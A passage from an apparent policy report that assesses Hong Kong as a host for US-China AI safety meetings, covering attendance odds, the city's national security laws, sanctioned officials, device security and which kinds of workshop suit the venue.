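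The argument is sound but incomplete, because some people on the American side would stay away from Hong Kong. Suppose that an engineer from Hangzhou has a 40% chance of reaching a workshop in Singapore and a 70% chance of reaching one in Hong Kong. Her American counterpart has a 90% chance of getting to Singapore but a 50% chance of getting his employer to approve Hong Kong. If these invented chances are independent, the two would meet in Singapore 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9) and in Hong Kong 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5), so choosing Hong Kong would not make a meeting more likely.

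If the American's chance of attending in Hong Kong were 75%, the two would meet there about 53% of the time, and Hong Kong would be clearly better. It is the better choice only if it raises the Chinese engineer's chance by a larger factor than it lowers the American's. Nobody has published the figures needed to work this out. Staff of the leading American laboratories contributed in Singapore, but none is among the named guests at Hong Kong's recent events, so the American's chance could be much lower there.

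### The security laws

Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June 2020. It punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces with sentences of up to life in prison, and it also applies to foreigners outside the city. In March 2024 the local legislature unanimously passed a second law, which covers offences such as espionage, theft of state secrets and foreign interference. Under this law, information about science and technology can be a state secret if disclosing it without authority would be likely to endanger national security.

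Participants in an AI dialogue could come close to committing these offences. An American might ask how a Chinese company's unreleased model did on a test for biological weapons risk, and a helpful answer could contain something that Beijing regards as secret. If the case came to court, the city's chief executive could decide whether the information was secret by issuing a certificate that binds the judges.

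Collusion with foreign forces is also a worry, because the offence includes asking a foreign country to impose sanctions on China. In December 2025 a court convicted the newspaper publisher Jimmy Lai of conspiring to collude, in a case largely about his calls for such measures. A Hong Kong scholar who told a former American official that the chip controls should stay would have to consider that case. An American who made the same argument might too, though prosecution would be far less likely.

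No one is known to have faced charges over an academic meeting on AI in Hong Kong. The police have mainly used the city's national security laws against local politicians, activists and journalists. Chinese participants are subject to mainland secrecy law wherever they go, so moving a meeting to Singapore would not let them speak freely about their employers' secrets. For Americans, Hong Kong is probably safer than Shanghai, since its courts usually sit in public and work in English. It is riskier than Geneva or Singapore for anyone who wants to discuss chip controls or Chinese military AI.

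Organisers can lower the risk by agreeing on topics beforehand and sticking to published material. The laws will still make people cautious, most of all the local academics whom organisers would want as facilitators.

### Sanctioned hosts

The US Treasury put John Lee on its strictest sanctions list in August 2020, when he was Hong Kong's security secretary, and added Paul Lam in March 2025. They spoke for the city at the dinner in November 2025 and the forum in December 2026. An American company's lawyer who saw their names on the programme might well tell its engineers not to attend.

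The sanctions are a real problem, but organisers can avoid it fairly easily. They apply to individual officials, not to the city or its universities. An American is unlikely to break the law by listening to a sanctioned official's speech, but probably would by paying him or signing a contract with him. A university could rent the room, sign the contracts and leave the government off the programme. Hong Kong's officials might dislike being left out of an event meant to raise the city's standing, so the organisers would have to settle this with them before announcing anything.

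### Phones and laptops

Guests should assume that Chinese security agencies could watch a meeting in Hong Kong. Beijing has had a national security office in the city since 2020, and the city's courts and police have no authority over what the office's staff do on duty. In March 2026 the local government changed its rules so that police investigating a national security case can demand the password to a phone or computer, and anyone who refuses can be jailed for up to a year.

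An American engineer would be foolish to take a laptop holding unreleased test results to Hong Kong. Bringing a clean device, the usual precaution, works as well there as anywhere, and a workshop on published methods needs little further protection. If the group wants to run a test, it can use an open-weight model on a computer that stays offline.

Keeping discussions secret from the Chinese government may also be unrealistic at any venue, because a Chinese participant might have to report on a meeting even if it were held in Switzerland. Her report would at least be her own summary, though, while a recording would also include any jokes, private complaints or careless criticism of her boss.

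### Which meetings suit Hong Kong

The table rates the city by the same tests as the other hosts, again with D for documented ratings and J for judgments.

| | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Entry and exit** | Good for Americans (D), uncertain for mainland AI staff (J) | No visa for Americans, but mainland exit bans apply |
| **Host's stake** | Large (J) | Beijing controls foreign affairs and promotes the city |
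| **Speech and devices** | Weak to fair (J) | Broad security laws, but open internet and English-language courts |
| **Governments' acceptance** | Good in Beijing (D), untested for serving American officials (J) | Public lists name only former officials and scholars |
| **Experts and models** | Strong on law and language (J), patchy on American models (D) | Gemini is available, Claude is not |
| **Cost** | Moderate to high (J) | Short trip from the mainland, about 15 hours from San Francisco |

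Hong Kong already works for public conferences and for closed discussions among scholars and former officials. These guests can usually travel, they know few technical secrets, and several have come more than once. The city is more convenient for them than Shanghai and nearly as good as Singapore.

Hong Kong is a poor place for joint tests of a restricted American model, and for talks on military AI or espionage. It would also be a poor place for official negotiations, unless both governments had already decided that they wanted the publicity of a Chinese venue, in which case Beijing or Shenzhen would suit them equally well.

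A technical workshop with mainland engineers is the most interesting case because Hong Kong could offer something there that Switzerland and Singapore may not. The organisers could start with a modest subject, such as how to report test conditions, and invite staff from Tencent or Huawei, who would have the shortest journey. Inviting Huawei would need particular care because the company is under American sanctions. Every participant could work from published documents and the same open-weight model.

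Translation is an even safer first subject. Engineers, lawyers and interpreters could spend two days writing matching English and Chinese definitions of a reportable AI incident, marking any terms they could not agree on. They would need no secret data and no access to Claude. Hong Kong has more of the necessary skills than any rival host.

The organiser of such a workshop could also publish, without naming anyone, how many mainland and how many American engineers it invited, and how many from each side received permission to come. If an organiser in Singapore did the same, people could see after a few meetings whether Hong Kong is easier to reach than Singapore.
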